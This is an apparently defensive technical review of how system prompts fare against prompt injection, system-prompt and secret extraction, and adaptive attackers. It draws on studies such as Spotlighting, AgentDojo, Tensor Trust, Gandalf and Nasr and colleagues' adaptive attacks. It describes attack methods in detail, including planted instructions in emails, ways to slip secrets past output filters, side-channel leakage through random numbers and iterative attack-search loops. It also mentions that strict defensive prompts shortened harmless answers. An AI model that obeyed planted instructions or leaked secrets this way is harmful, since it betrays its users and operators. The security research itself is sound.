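OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described further training to recognise risk that emerges over a conversation. It also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations, for a limited time and only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

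On difficult test cases within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so we can't tell how often the model still fails. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A developer can't copy the training, but could have a model write similar summaries.

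Anthropic has used reminders. Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, a user site's account rather than a company statement, describes them as instructions that the system silently adds to the end of a user's message when the conversation passes a certain length or a classifier flags something. The experiments favour this position, but some users strongly objected to the reminders. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes one whose long chats all "turned into a meta discussion about how annoying the long conversation reminders are". Others said that Claude became critical after a productive start.

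These complaints come without a count, so they don't show how common the problem was, but they do fit the drift experiments. A reminder pulls a model back towards its original instructions, and someone who has spent hours developing a shared tone with it may experience that as a sudden change of personality. Developers might avoid some of the irritation by restating only the rules that matter to the application and telling the model not to discuss them.

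Anthropic has also let Claude end conversations in rare, extreme cases. The user can't send more messages in that chat, but can start a new one immediately or edit and retry an earlier message. Retrying lets users keep valuable work from the conversation, but it also lets an attacker return to the point just before the refusal. A developer who copies this feature can decide whether to allow edits.

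The measures a company adds to its own apps may not protect a bot built on the same model. Anthropic's *System Prompts* states that updates to the prompts for its website and mobile apps do not apply to the API. The pharmacy's developer has to write the rules, decide when to repeat them and test the bot in conversations as long as those its customers have.

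## Can a prompt stop instructions hidden in documents and web pages?

An assistant that reads email or web pages has to tell its user's instructions from those that other people have written there.

Suppose the pharmacy chain also gives its staff an assistant that handles email. A supplier writes, "Delivery moved to Tuesday. Please confirm." If a staff member has asked only for a summary, the assistant should mention the request and send nothing. If they have asked it to deal with routine deliveries, it should confirm. The email is the same in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from its wording what to do.

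A check for harmful content can't reliably detect hidden instructions either. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account, which is ordinary when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from a document. The Microsoft researchers first tried a system prompt that told the model not to follow instructions in the document. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this barely changed the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of documents whose planted instruction took over the reply.

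### One email under Spotlighting

Spotlighting alters the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and explains the alteration in the system prompt. It has three forms.

| Form | The email as the model receives it | What the system prompt explains |
|---|---|---|
| None | `Delivery moved to Tuesday. Please confirm.` | Nothing |
| Delimiting | `<<Delivery moved to Tuesday. Please confirm.>>` | The document lies between these symbols |
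| Marking | `Delivery^moved^to^Tuesday.^Please^confirm.` | The document has this character between its words |
| Encoding | `RGVsaXZlcnkgbW92ZWQgdG8gVHVlc2RheS4gUGxlYXNlIGNvbmZpcm0u` | The document is in base64, a standard code that capable models can read |

In all three forms, the system prompt also tells the model never to obey instructions in the document. Delimiting shows only where the document starts and ends, while marking and encoding change the text throughout.

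Hines and colleagues tested Spotlighting on 1,000 artificial documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 60%. Delimiting roughly halved it, marking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the ASR was 8.0% with marking and 1.8% with encoding. The models tested are now obsolete, and all the attacks were variations on one simple idea. The researchers also counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its task, but a real attack could succeed even if the assistant finished the summary and then did what the attacker wanted.

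Marking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 did well on most of the benchmarks with encoded text.

An attacker who knows the delimiters can include them in a document so that planted text appears to lie outside it. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against using fixed symbols as delimiters and suggest choosing a new random mark for every call. If the mark has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*^*k* chance of guessing it, or about 1 in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* gives developers similar advice.

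It is less clear why Spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues intended it to show the model where text came from, but acknowledged that they did not really understand the effect. Google tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger the model. If so, they may not have made the model much better at telling data from commands, and an attack that doesn't depend on those phrases could still succeed.

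Hines and colleagues also added a few examples of a model declining to follow a planted instruction, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate fell below 5%. They distrusted this result because the examples resembled the test attacks.

### Repeating the user's task

Prompt sandwiching leaves the document unchanged and repeats the task after it. In an example from Schulhoff's *Sandwich Defense*, the prompt asks for a translation into French, gives the text, and ends with "Remember, you are translating the above text to French." When an assistant uses tools, the application can add a reminder of the user's task after every tool response, as *RAISED* (2026) illustrates, but each reminder makes the context longer.

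Sandwiching resembles Self-Reminder, but it restates what the user wants instead of telling the model to be responsible. It also puts trusted text just before the reply, where warnings and refusals worked well in several earlier experiments.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both defences on assistants that use tools. It combines 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking applications with attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger, to make 629 test cases. A program checks whether the money or email was sent, so the score doesn't depend on a judge model that the planted text might also mislead.

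With sandwiching, the ASR on GPT-4o was 27.8%. For the same attack without a defence, the study gives 47.7% in one place and 57.7% in another. Sandwiching also raised the share of tasks GPT-4o completed with no attack from 69.0% to 85.5%, presumably by emphasising the original request.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) later tested Spotlighting and sandwiching against AgentDojo's static attacks and measured an attack success rate as low as 1%. A low rate on any static set of attacks is weak evidence of security, and Debenedetti and colleagues list testing a defence with only the default attacks as an unsuitable use of their AgentDojo benchmark.

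Prompt-based defences do much worse on other fixed test sets. In *Semantic Overlays* (2026), at least 84% of attacks on AlpacaFarm succeeded with every prompt-based defence tried. Spotlighting did improve a measure of how well models separate instructions from data, by about 24 points on Qwen and 37 on Llama.

### Text that seems to belong to the task

Nasr and colleagues explain that both defences assume planted text works by distracting the model from what the user wants. But text that looks like part of the task can work without distracting the model. Suppose the supplier's email says the pharmacy must complete an extra step before it can confirm Tuesday's delivery. A reminder to confirm the delivery then makes the extra step seem more necessary. Planted text of this kind got past sandwiching, and attackers who revised their text defeated both defences more than 95% of the time.

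Spotlighting should do better here, since it labels the whole email as data. But the assistant still needs information from the email to do its job. A genuine email might explain how to confirm a delivery, and the marks don't show whether such an explanation is true.

*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested the defences against planted text that imitates the surrounding document. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, and each result is based on 90 attacks. In the paraphrasing defence, a model rewrites the document before the assistant reads it.

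| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 14.4% | 6.7% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Llama | 22.2% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Gemini | 21.1% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |

Spotlighting and sandwiching made almost no difference on two of the three models. Paraphrasing helped on all three, but *PARSE* (2026) warns that the method rewrites genuine statements of authority along with planted ones. A pharmacy, for example, would have to make sure that paraphrasing never changed a dose.

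Some planted text contains false statements instead of instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that current defences try to isolate or detect commands, so they miss false statements. Such statements don't always work, however. In one experiment the paper cites, planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

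Persuasion can be hard to tell apart from an attack. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, propose distinguishing them by what the text's owner has the authority to decide. A job applicant may describe their qualifications but not decide who is hired. By this rule, a supplier may praise its cough syrup on its own page, but a line telling the pharmacy bot to recommend it is an attack.

### Training models to rank instructions

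A defensive prompt can work only if the model gives it more weight than the text it warns about. To achieve this, *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed a ranking of system, user and tool text.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to answer as it would answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction in a web page as conflicting.

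The trained model also resisted kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of its training, including instructions planted in the output of tools other than a browser. A system message explaining the ranking worked much less well than training, but adding it to the trained model sometimes helped further.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, another OpenAI study, express the ranking as a rule. Let *B* be the set of replies that the higher-ranked instructions allow, and *C* the set that satisfies the next instruction down. Then

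new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if *B* and *C* overlap; otherwise *B* stays the same.

If the developer requires replies in English and an email contains an instruction to reply in French, the model can't follow both, so it ignores the one in the email. But if the user asks for a summary and the email contains an instruction to forward a message as well, the model could do both, so the rule as written would allow the forwarding. Wallace and colleagues avoid this problem by giving web pages no authority to issue instructions. A developer's prompt should likewise state both that the user outranks documents and that documents can't add steps to a task.

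### How reliably models follow the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. The table shows how often seven of the configurations followed the higher-ranked requirement, along with the average for all 32. The last two columns split the tool-text results by whether the system prompt contained a warning about tool text.

| Model | System over user | User over tool, all tests | User over tool, no warning | User over tool, detailed warning |
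|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% | 89.3% | 81.4% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 56.0% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

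A model that obeys its system prompt may still obey instructions in a web page, as Grok 4.20 often did. A detailed warning nearly tripled Grok's score but barely changed Nova's, although the two models started at almost the same level. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that stating the hierarchy in the prompt offered little benefit on an earlier benchmark, IHEval (2025). The newer results suggest that the benefit depends on the model.

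Models were better at resisting planted instructions to take suspicious actions than planted instructions to change their answers. On average, they resisted instructions to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but instructions to misreport what a tool had returned only 45.4% of the time. A planted product recommendation is more like the second case.

The attacks in this benchmark came from fixed templates, so a model with a perfect score may still be vulnerable to others. Wang and colleagues used an attacking model that revised its planted text up to 12 times. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were among the most robust of the undefended assistants they tested, but more than 20% of attacks still succeeded against each.

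One weakness is that a model may infer authority from the text itself, and planted text can claim authority or expertise. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's position, or a plain statement that it comes from the user, can affect which role the model assigns to it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a study in which models responded more to claims of authority or expertise than to the formal ranking.

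Further training helps models resist hidden instructions. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model that kept revising its messages, and its average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal collection of fixed prompt injections, its score rose from 44% to 100%. Sandwiching made the original model more robust but slightly less capable. After the training, sandwiching and similar additions improved robustness too little to justify the loss in capability, and some made the model less robust. A developer should therefore test a defensive prompt again whenever the provider updates the model.

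### Limiting what the assistant can do

A developer can also limit the harm an assistant could do by following a planted instruction. If the pharmacy's assistant has no tool for sending email, no text in its inbox can make it send one. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so it holds whatever the model outputs.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple version in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted text, and the application removes the rest. This cut GPT-4o's attack success rate to 7.5%, compared with 27.8% with sandwiching. It worked because many tasks only required reading information, while the attacks required sending or changing something. In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack. The method also fails when the assistant can't know in advance which tools it will need.

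CaMeL, a stricter design, plans the steps from the user's request alone and uses software to control what untrusted data can influence. Wang and colleagues compared it with prompts on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash both to run the assistant and to revise the attacks.

| Defence | ASR | Task score without an attack | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
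| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 1.0× |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% | 1.09× |
| Sandwiching | 20.8% | 73.6% | 1.13× |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% | 2.31× |

The prompts were cheap and stopped at least half of the successful attacks. CaMeL stopped all of them, but its task score was less than half the undefended assistant's. This result may somewhat overstate CaMeL's protection, since the researchers acknowledge limitations in how they delivered the planted text to it.

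A pharmacy can choose limits that suit a narrow job and lose less functionality. Its email assistant could draft replies for staff to send. If the assistant also pays invoices, the software could allow payments only to known accounts and below a set maximum. Limits on these details matter because an attacker may only need to change an action the assistant was already going to take. On AppWorld, attacks that did this, for example by changing the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a step.

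Removing tools won't stop the help bot from recommending one brand of cough syrup, because it still has to answer customers. To prevent that, the developer could have the software take product recommendations from a list that the pharmacy maintains, which a supplier's web page can't change.

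## Can a prompt make a model keep a secret?

The pharmacy help bot's system prompt contains a staff discount code, and the simplest way to protect the code is to add an instruction not to reveal it. Researchers can test this instruction without a judge model, because an attacker either gets the code or doesn't. That makes secrets well suited to public contests in which some people write defences and others try to break them.

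A secret is also unusually hard to protect. A harmful answer usually needs some length and detail to be useful, but a discount code is only a few characters long, and a model can spell it out, translate it, hint at it or give it away in pieces. One leak is enough to make the code public, since whoever gets it can post it online.

### Tensor Trust

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game that simulates a bank. Each player protects an account with an opening defence, an access code and a closing defence. The game puts whatever an attacker types between the two defences and sends it all to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the model replies "access granted", the attacker takes some of the account's money; otherwise, the owner earns a little. The owner can save a defence only if the correct code opens the account, which rules out prompts that refuse everybody. Attackers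 can't see the defence, but players can see the attacks on their own accounts, so successful methods spread quickly.

Players submitted 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences. In prompt hijacking, the attacker overrode the defence and got access without the code. In prompt extraction, the model revealed enough of the defence for the attacker to work out the code and enter it. Extraction was possible because many owners had written the code into their instructions.

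Toyer and colleagues built a benchmark for each kind of attack, with 775 examples of hijacking and 569 of extraction. They kept only attacks that succeeded against at least two of three reference models, so the scores measure how well other models resist attacks already known to work. The table also shows how often each model accepted the correct code.

| Model | Hijacking resisted | Correct codes accepted | Extraction resisted | Correct codes accepted |
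|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69.1% | 89.5% |
| Claude 2.0 | 53.1% | 52.7% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Llama-2-70B Chat | 50.1% | 45.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | 66.1% | 19.1% | 44.9% | 17.4% |

GPT-4 did best, but it still printed the access code in about three of every ten extraction attacks. The smallest Llama model resisted more attacks than the largest, partly because it refused everyone, including people who had the right code.

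The extraction scores understate leaks because they count only replies that contain the exact code. In the game, the model also gave codes away in translation, as riddles, or in parts that the attacker had to combine. A self-check may not catch these leaks either. In a separate test on 230 replies, GPT-4 missed 16% of the leaks and GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 87%. Some refusals from the Llama models also leaked part of the prompt by explaining too much.

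Toyer and colleagues sampled successful defences and found mostly plain instructions. Many were instructions to grant access for one specific input and reject everything else. Others used a warning that the visitor's text was untrusted, a security-system role for the model, delimiters around the input, or repeated rules with added examples. The researchers didn't compare these with failed defences, so it isn't clear which features made them work. Moving the text between system and user messages had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that version predates OpenAI's published work on the instruction hierarchy.

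### Prompts and filters at SaTML

In *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) report the results of a contest held at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Defenders could add filters to their prompts.

The organisers put a random six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-70B. Each defending team could add up to 512 characters of instructions, plus a short program and another model call to edit the model's replies. Of 72 defences, 44 passed a check that the model stayed useful for ordinary questions. Attackers could practise freely on copies containing other secrets. They then had ten guesses at the real one and lost points for each chat they used.

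Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, but they extracted a secret in only 5,461 of the 137,063 chats (4%). The published breakdown implies that 3.3% of chats with one attacker message succeeded, compared with 11.3% of those with four to seven messages and 5.5% of those with eight or more. This pattern may be partly due to attackers abandoning chats that were going badly.

All three winning defences used decoys, which are false secrets placed in the prompt to mislead attackers. Because the decoys never changed, attackers could collect them and tell the model to ignore them. The winners' programs also deleted the secret and simple variants of it from replies, so attackers had the model describe its characters in a form the program didn't recognise. Some filters changed the response only when it contained the real secret, which let attackers confirm a guess without using up one of their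 ten guesses.

Models that followed instructions better weren't always easier to defend. One winning team noted that six of the seven best defences used Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following the defensive prompt. Once an attacker had got past that prompt, GPT-3.5 could also follow complicated instructions for disguising the secret.

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that attackers are likely to evade filters even when the defender knows the exact string to block, and that tests need adaptive attackers and multi-turn conversations. They thought workarounds such as decoys were probably more successful than trying to protect the real secret directly. The contest couldn't test the most obvious workaround, keeping the secret out of the prompt, because its rules required the secret to be in it.

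### What stricter defences do to ordinary answers

In Gandalf, a game run by the security company Lakera, players try to extract a password from a model's system prompt. For *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), the company randomly assigned players to different models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o mini), tasks and orders of defences. It collected 279,675 prompts in late 2024.

The hardest level combined a detailed defensive prompt, a filter for certain words and a second model call that checked for attacks. Players who reached this level were skilled, having already beaten each defence separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat it, depending on the bot's task. When the researchers resubmitted the last prompt from each session, only 14.5% of the attacks triggered all three defences, so each one caught attacks that others missed. Ending a session after three blocked messages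 would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past the combined defence.

Pfister and colleagues also measured the effect on ordinary users. They sent the bots 1,000 general prompts and 60 harmless ones designed to look suspicious. The detailed defensive prompt made answers significantly shorter and changed their content, even when the bot didn't refuse. A short defensive prompt had a smaller effect. Over-refusal benchmarks count only refusals, so they would miss this change. The researchers didn't rate the answers' quality, and shorter answers aren't necessarily worse. Still, a pharmacy wouldn't want an instruction about a discount code to shorten its bot's advice on side effects.

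Bots limited to certain topics were somewhat harder to attack. With GPT-4o mini, players beat an average of 1.12 levels against these bots, compared with 1.50 against a general chatbot. This advantage disappeared among the few players who reached the hardest level.

### An email contest in 2026

A newer model did much better in a contest that Irarrázaval (2026) describes in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*. The target was an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to a file of credentials. Its prompt included fifteen lines of instructions never to reveal the file's contents or run commands from an email. In three days, 1,600 senders sent it 4,000 emails, and none obtained the secret. By June, according to the software developer Willison (2026), about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts without success.

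Irarrázaval concluded that simple instructions work, but nobody ran the contest without them, so the model's training may be the main reason nobody extracted the secret. Irarrázaval also thinks the choice of model probably explains this result.

The attackers also got little feedback, because the assistant normally sent no reply, according to the contest's website, hackmyclaw (2026). Most people made one-off attempts. The number of attacks may also have made the assistant more suspicious than it would be with a real inbox, where most messages would be ordinary. It recorded in its memory that it was probably facing a security exercise, and it began to skip emails as likely attacks.

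If the attempts were independent and equally strong, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. That limit doesn't apply to a more skilled attacker or one who can hold a conversation. Willison still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### Extracting the whole prompt

Developers may want to hide all of a system prompt, because a competitor could copy it or an attacker could look for exceptions in its rules. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 list of risks from the security organisation OWASP that includes "System Prompt Leakage". Attackers have moved from handwritten requests to automated methods, according to *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026). One method reconstructs the prompt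 from a model's answers to a fixed set of inputs.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses among 28 kinds of approach and learns which ones work on each model. With 20 attempts per model, the agent succeeded on all 41 commercial models by the study's measure. This is a different team from the one behind Directed Representation Optimization.

The researchers didn't have the true prompts, so they checked whether different attempts produced similar text. A model could pass this check by repeatedly inventing the same plausible prompt. More than a quarter of the models named the wrong company as their developer, which suggests that some of the recovered text was invented. The evidence is better for one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its extracted prompt closely matched a copy that someone had recovered from the program's files, with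 a similarity score of 0.94.

In a controlled test on four leading models, the researchers knew the prompts, so they could measure how much a defence helped. Telling the model not to reveal its prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%. Describing the known kinds of attack in the prompt reduced it by 18.4%.

### Leaks through ordinary answers

A model can give away a secret without writing it. Suppose a prompt tells a model to protect a two-digit number from 00 to 99, and a user asks for random two-digit numbers. If the model avoids the secret and chooses evenly among the other 99 numbers, a user who asks enough times can identify the secret as the number that never appears. After 1,000 draws, each of the other numbers has only about a 0.004% chance of being missing.

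In tests by Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, 2026), eight commercial models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret, but some still leaked it through their answers to harmless requests. The researchers trained small models to recognise how each commercial model changed its answers to protect the secret. Using only harmless requests, they recovered every two-digit secret they tested on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as 82% of four-digit secrets on Opus and 44% on Gemini. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano revealed nothing measurable about four-digit secrets.

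These are the best results across many kinds of request and decoding methods. The attacker also has to know the secret's length, and the method worked mainly on lists of numbers. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing.

More forceful instructions sometimes made the secret easier to recover. The table shows the share of digits that the researchers recovered from two-digit secrets. Guessing would recover 10%.

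| Model | One short sentence | Standard instruction | Long formal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.4% | 43.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 42.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5% | 70.3% | 68.3% |

Fairoze and colleagues attribute this to the model avoiding the secret more strongly. But they trained their decoders only on the standard instruction, so the low scores for the short sentence may partly reflect unfamiliar wording. Unfamiliar wording can't explain why the formal policy, which was also new to the decoders, leaked more than the standard instruction on two models. The test used only ten secrets, so the exact figures are uncertain.

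Stricter wording reduced leakage from the open model Qwen3-8B but didn't stop it. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, used a single list of numbers from the model to tell which of four PINs, if any, was in the prompt. They were right 79.2% of the time with an ordinary secrecy instruction and 44.0% with a warning about a leakage audit, compared with 20% for guessing. From about 20 lists, they recovered 24 of 50 four-digit PINs exactly. Their method requires the model's weights, so it doesn't work directly on a closed commercial model.

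A model can also leak a secret word without writing it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked for a story. The word never appeared, but a second model could pick which of two stories went with it up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most models avoided related topics so thoroughly that the avoidance was detectable. The instruction still cut correct guesses of the exact word from 45 in 210 trials to 2. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. A bot that mostly answers questions about opening hours probably leaks little this way too, provided it declines to write stories or random numbers.

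### What belongs in a prompt

A prompt should contain nothing that would do harm if disclosed. The pharmacy can have staff log in and let its checkout software apply the discount, so the model never needs the code. The house rules can stay in the prompt if the developer writes them assuming customers will read them. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its apps.

The same rule applies to files, tool results and anything else the model reads, but some tasks need private data. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues tested personal assistants whose files contained a Social Security number. Direct requests for the number failed, but planted instructions to encode it in a feature of the reply recovered all nine digits from Claude Opus 4.6 in 52 of 70 trials. When an assistant must read private data, the developer can limit who sees its answers. For example, the pharmacy's software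 could let the bot open only the logged-in customer's record, so a leak would go to someone entitled to the information.

A secrecy instruction may still deter casual attempts. The refusals of direct requests and the email contest both support this. A separate detector can also help. The one in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) is effective against naive attempts in a single message but is limited against attackers who adapt over several turns.

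Deterrence is worthwhile when a leak would only be embarrassing or make the bot easier to copy. It is not enough to protect a discount code. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the code would have less than a 2% chance of staying secret through 4,000 attempts. A developer who adds a secrecy instruction for the house rules should keep it short, since the detailed prompt in Gandalf changed ordinary answers more than the short one. The pharmacy should also cancel the old discount code, because someone may already have extracted it in a form that a search of the chat logs would miss.

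## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence?

Most of the low attack success rates (ASRs) for prompt-based defences come from static attack sets. In the contests over secrets, attackers could revise failed attempts, and at SaTML they broke every defence.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They pointed out that computer security has long judged a defence by the strongest attacker who knows how it works. Most studies of language models had instead reused old attack collections or run standard attack programs without adjusting them to the defence.

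### How the attacks adapted

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. At the second level, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, but the outputs include the probability of each possible token. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished text, as a visitor to the pharmacy bot does. They assumed a large computing budget at every level because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing that would take.

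All their attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Run them against the defended system and score how close each one came.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Use these, and the system's responses to them, to write the next candidates.

A program can follow these steps with gradients if it has the target model's weights. It can also use reinforcement learning, which updates an attacking model's weights to favour attempts that scored well, or a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. In the researchers' search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new candidates at a time, and a second model scored each from 1 to 10 after reading the target's response. Each search could use up to 800 attempts.

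People can follow the same steps. More than 500 entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, where they wrote text for an assistant to find in its tool results. They watched its reasoning and actions live and learned from an automatic check whether they had succeeded. Shorter attacks earned more points, so participants kept revising attacks that already worked. A real attacker who plants text in a supplier's email would rarely get this much feedback.

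### Three prompt-based defences

Three of the 12 defences work through the prompt alone. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, sandwiching repeats the user's task after that text, and Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) adds a string of tokens found by a search. The researchers tested the first two on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of AgentDojo's fixed attack, then that of the adaptive search.

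| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign-70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |

Among defended models that weren't already at zero, MetaSecAlign had the study's lowest ASR for fixed attacks, at 1%. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, and its ASR was only 5% with no added defence, so the low figure is mostly due to that training. The search reached an ASR of at least 95% on all of the four models except GPT-5 Mini.

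GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time in all three conditions, but the search succeeded in three-quarters of cases when the model had no defence. Spotlighting cut that to 47%, a difference of about 22 cases. This result doesn't fit Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt-based defences made models no more robust. They expect that a bigger budget would also produce a high attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this. They also ran the search only once per case, and its results vary a lot between runs.

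In the contest, participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. The success rate per submission is more informative, because these totals depend on how many attacks people submitted. That rate was higher with Spotlighting than without it on four of six models and lower on two. For example, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. The results for sandwiching were just as mixed. Neither defence gave consistent protection, but this is poor evidence that they make attacks easier, because each comparison used a single task and participants may have applied what they learned on one version to the other.

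The reinforcement learning attack reached an ASR of 98% against RPO on HarmBench, and the gradient attack reached 96%. Both had more access than an ordinary user, since the reinforcement learning attack used the probability of the harmful answer as part of its score and the gradient attack needed the model's weights. The study gives no matching rates for the undefended model, so these results show that attackers with such access can break RPO, but not whether RPO lowered their success rates.

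Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without these three defences. Persisting with ordinary methods was apparently enough, so attackers didn't need a special trick for each defence. But the researchers don't give counts of each kind, so this is an impression from reading the attacks.

The study didn't test example refusals, Self-Reminder, Goal Prioritization or a self-check for harm. Example refusals had already done badly on Vicuna when attackers optimised token strings against them. The closest thing to a self-check in the study was MELON, which runs the assistant a second time with a harmless summarising task and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions both times. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it.

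### Ten tries against a reminder and a self-check

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) fills part of this gap. It tests a version of Self-Reminder that places the reminder only after the user's message, and a version of Spotlighting that marks the whole message as data. The layered defence combines the two and adds a self-check, in which the same model reviews its draft answer in a new context.

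The fixed test used one prompt for each of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote its own prompt, read the defended model's reply and revised the prompt up to ten times. The table gives the share of requests for which an attack succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten tries | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
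| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, Self-Reminder and Spotlighting did equally well in the fixed test, but after ten tries Spotlighting had failed on almost twice as many requests. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating a message as data, whereas a plain safety obligation gives the attacker less to dispute. They did not design the two prompts to be compared with each other, so the difference may also come from the particular wordings.

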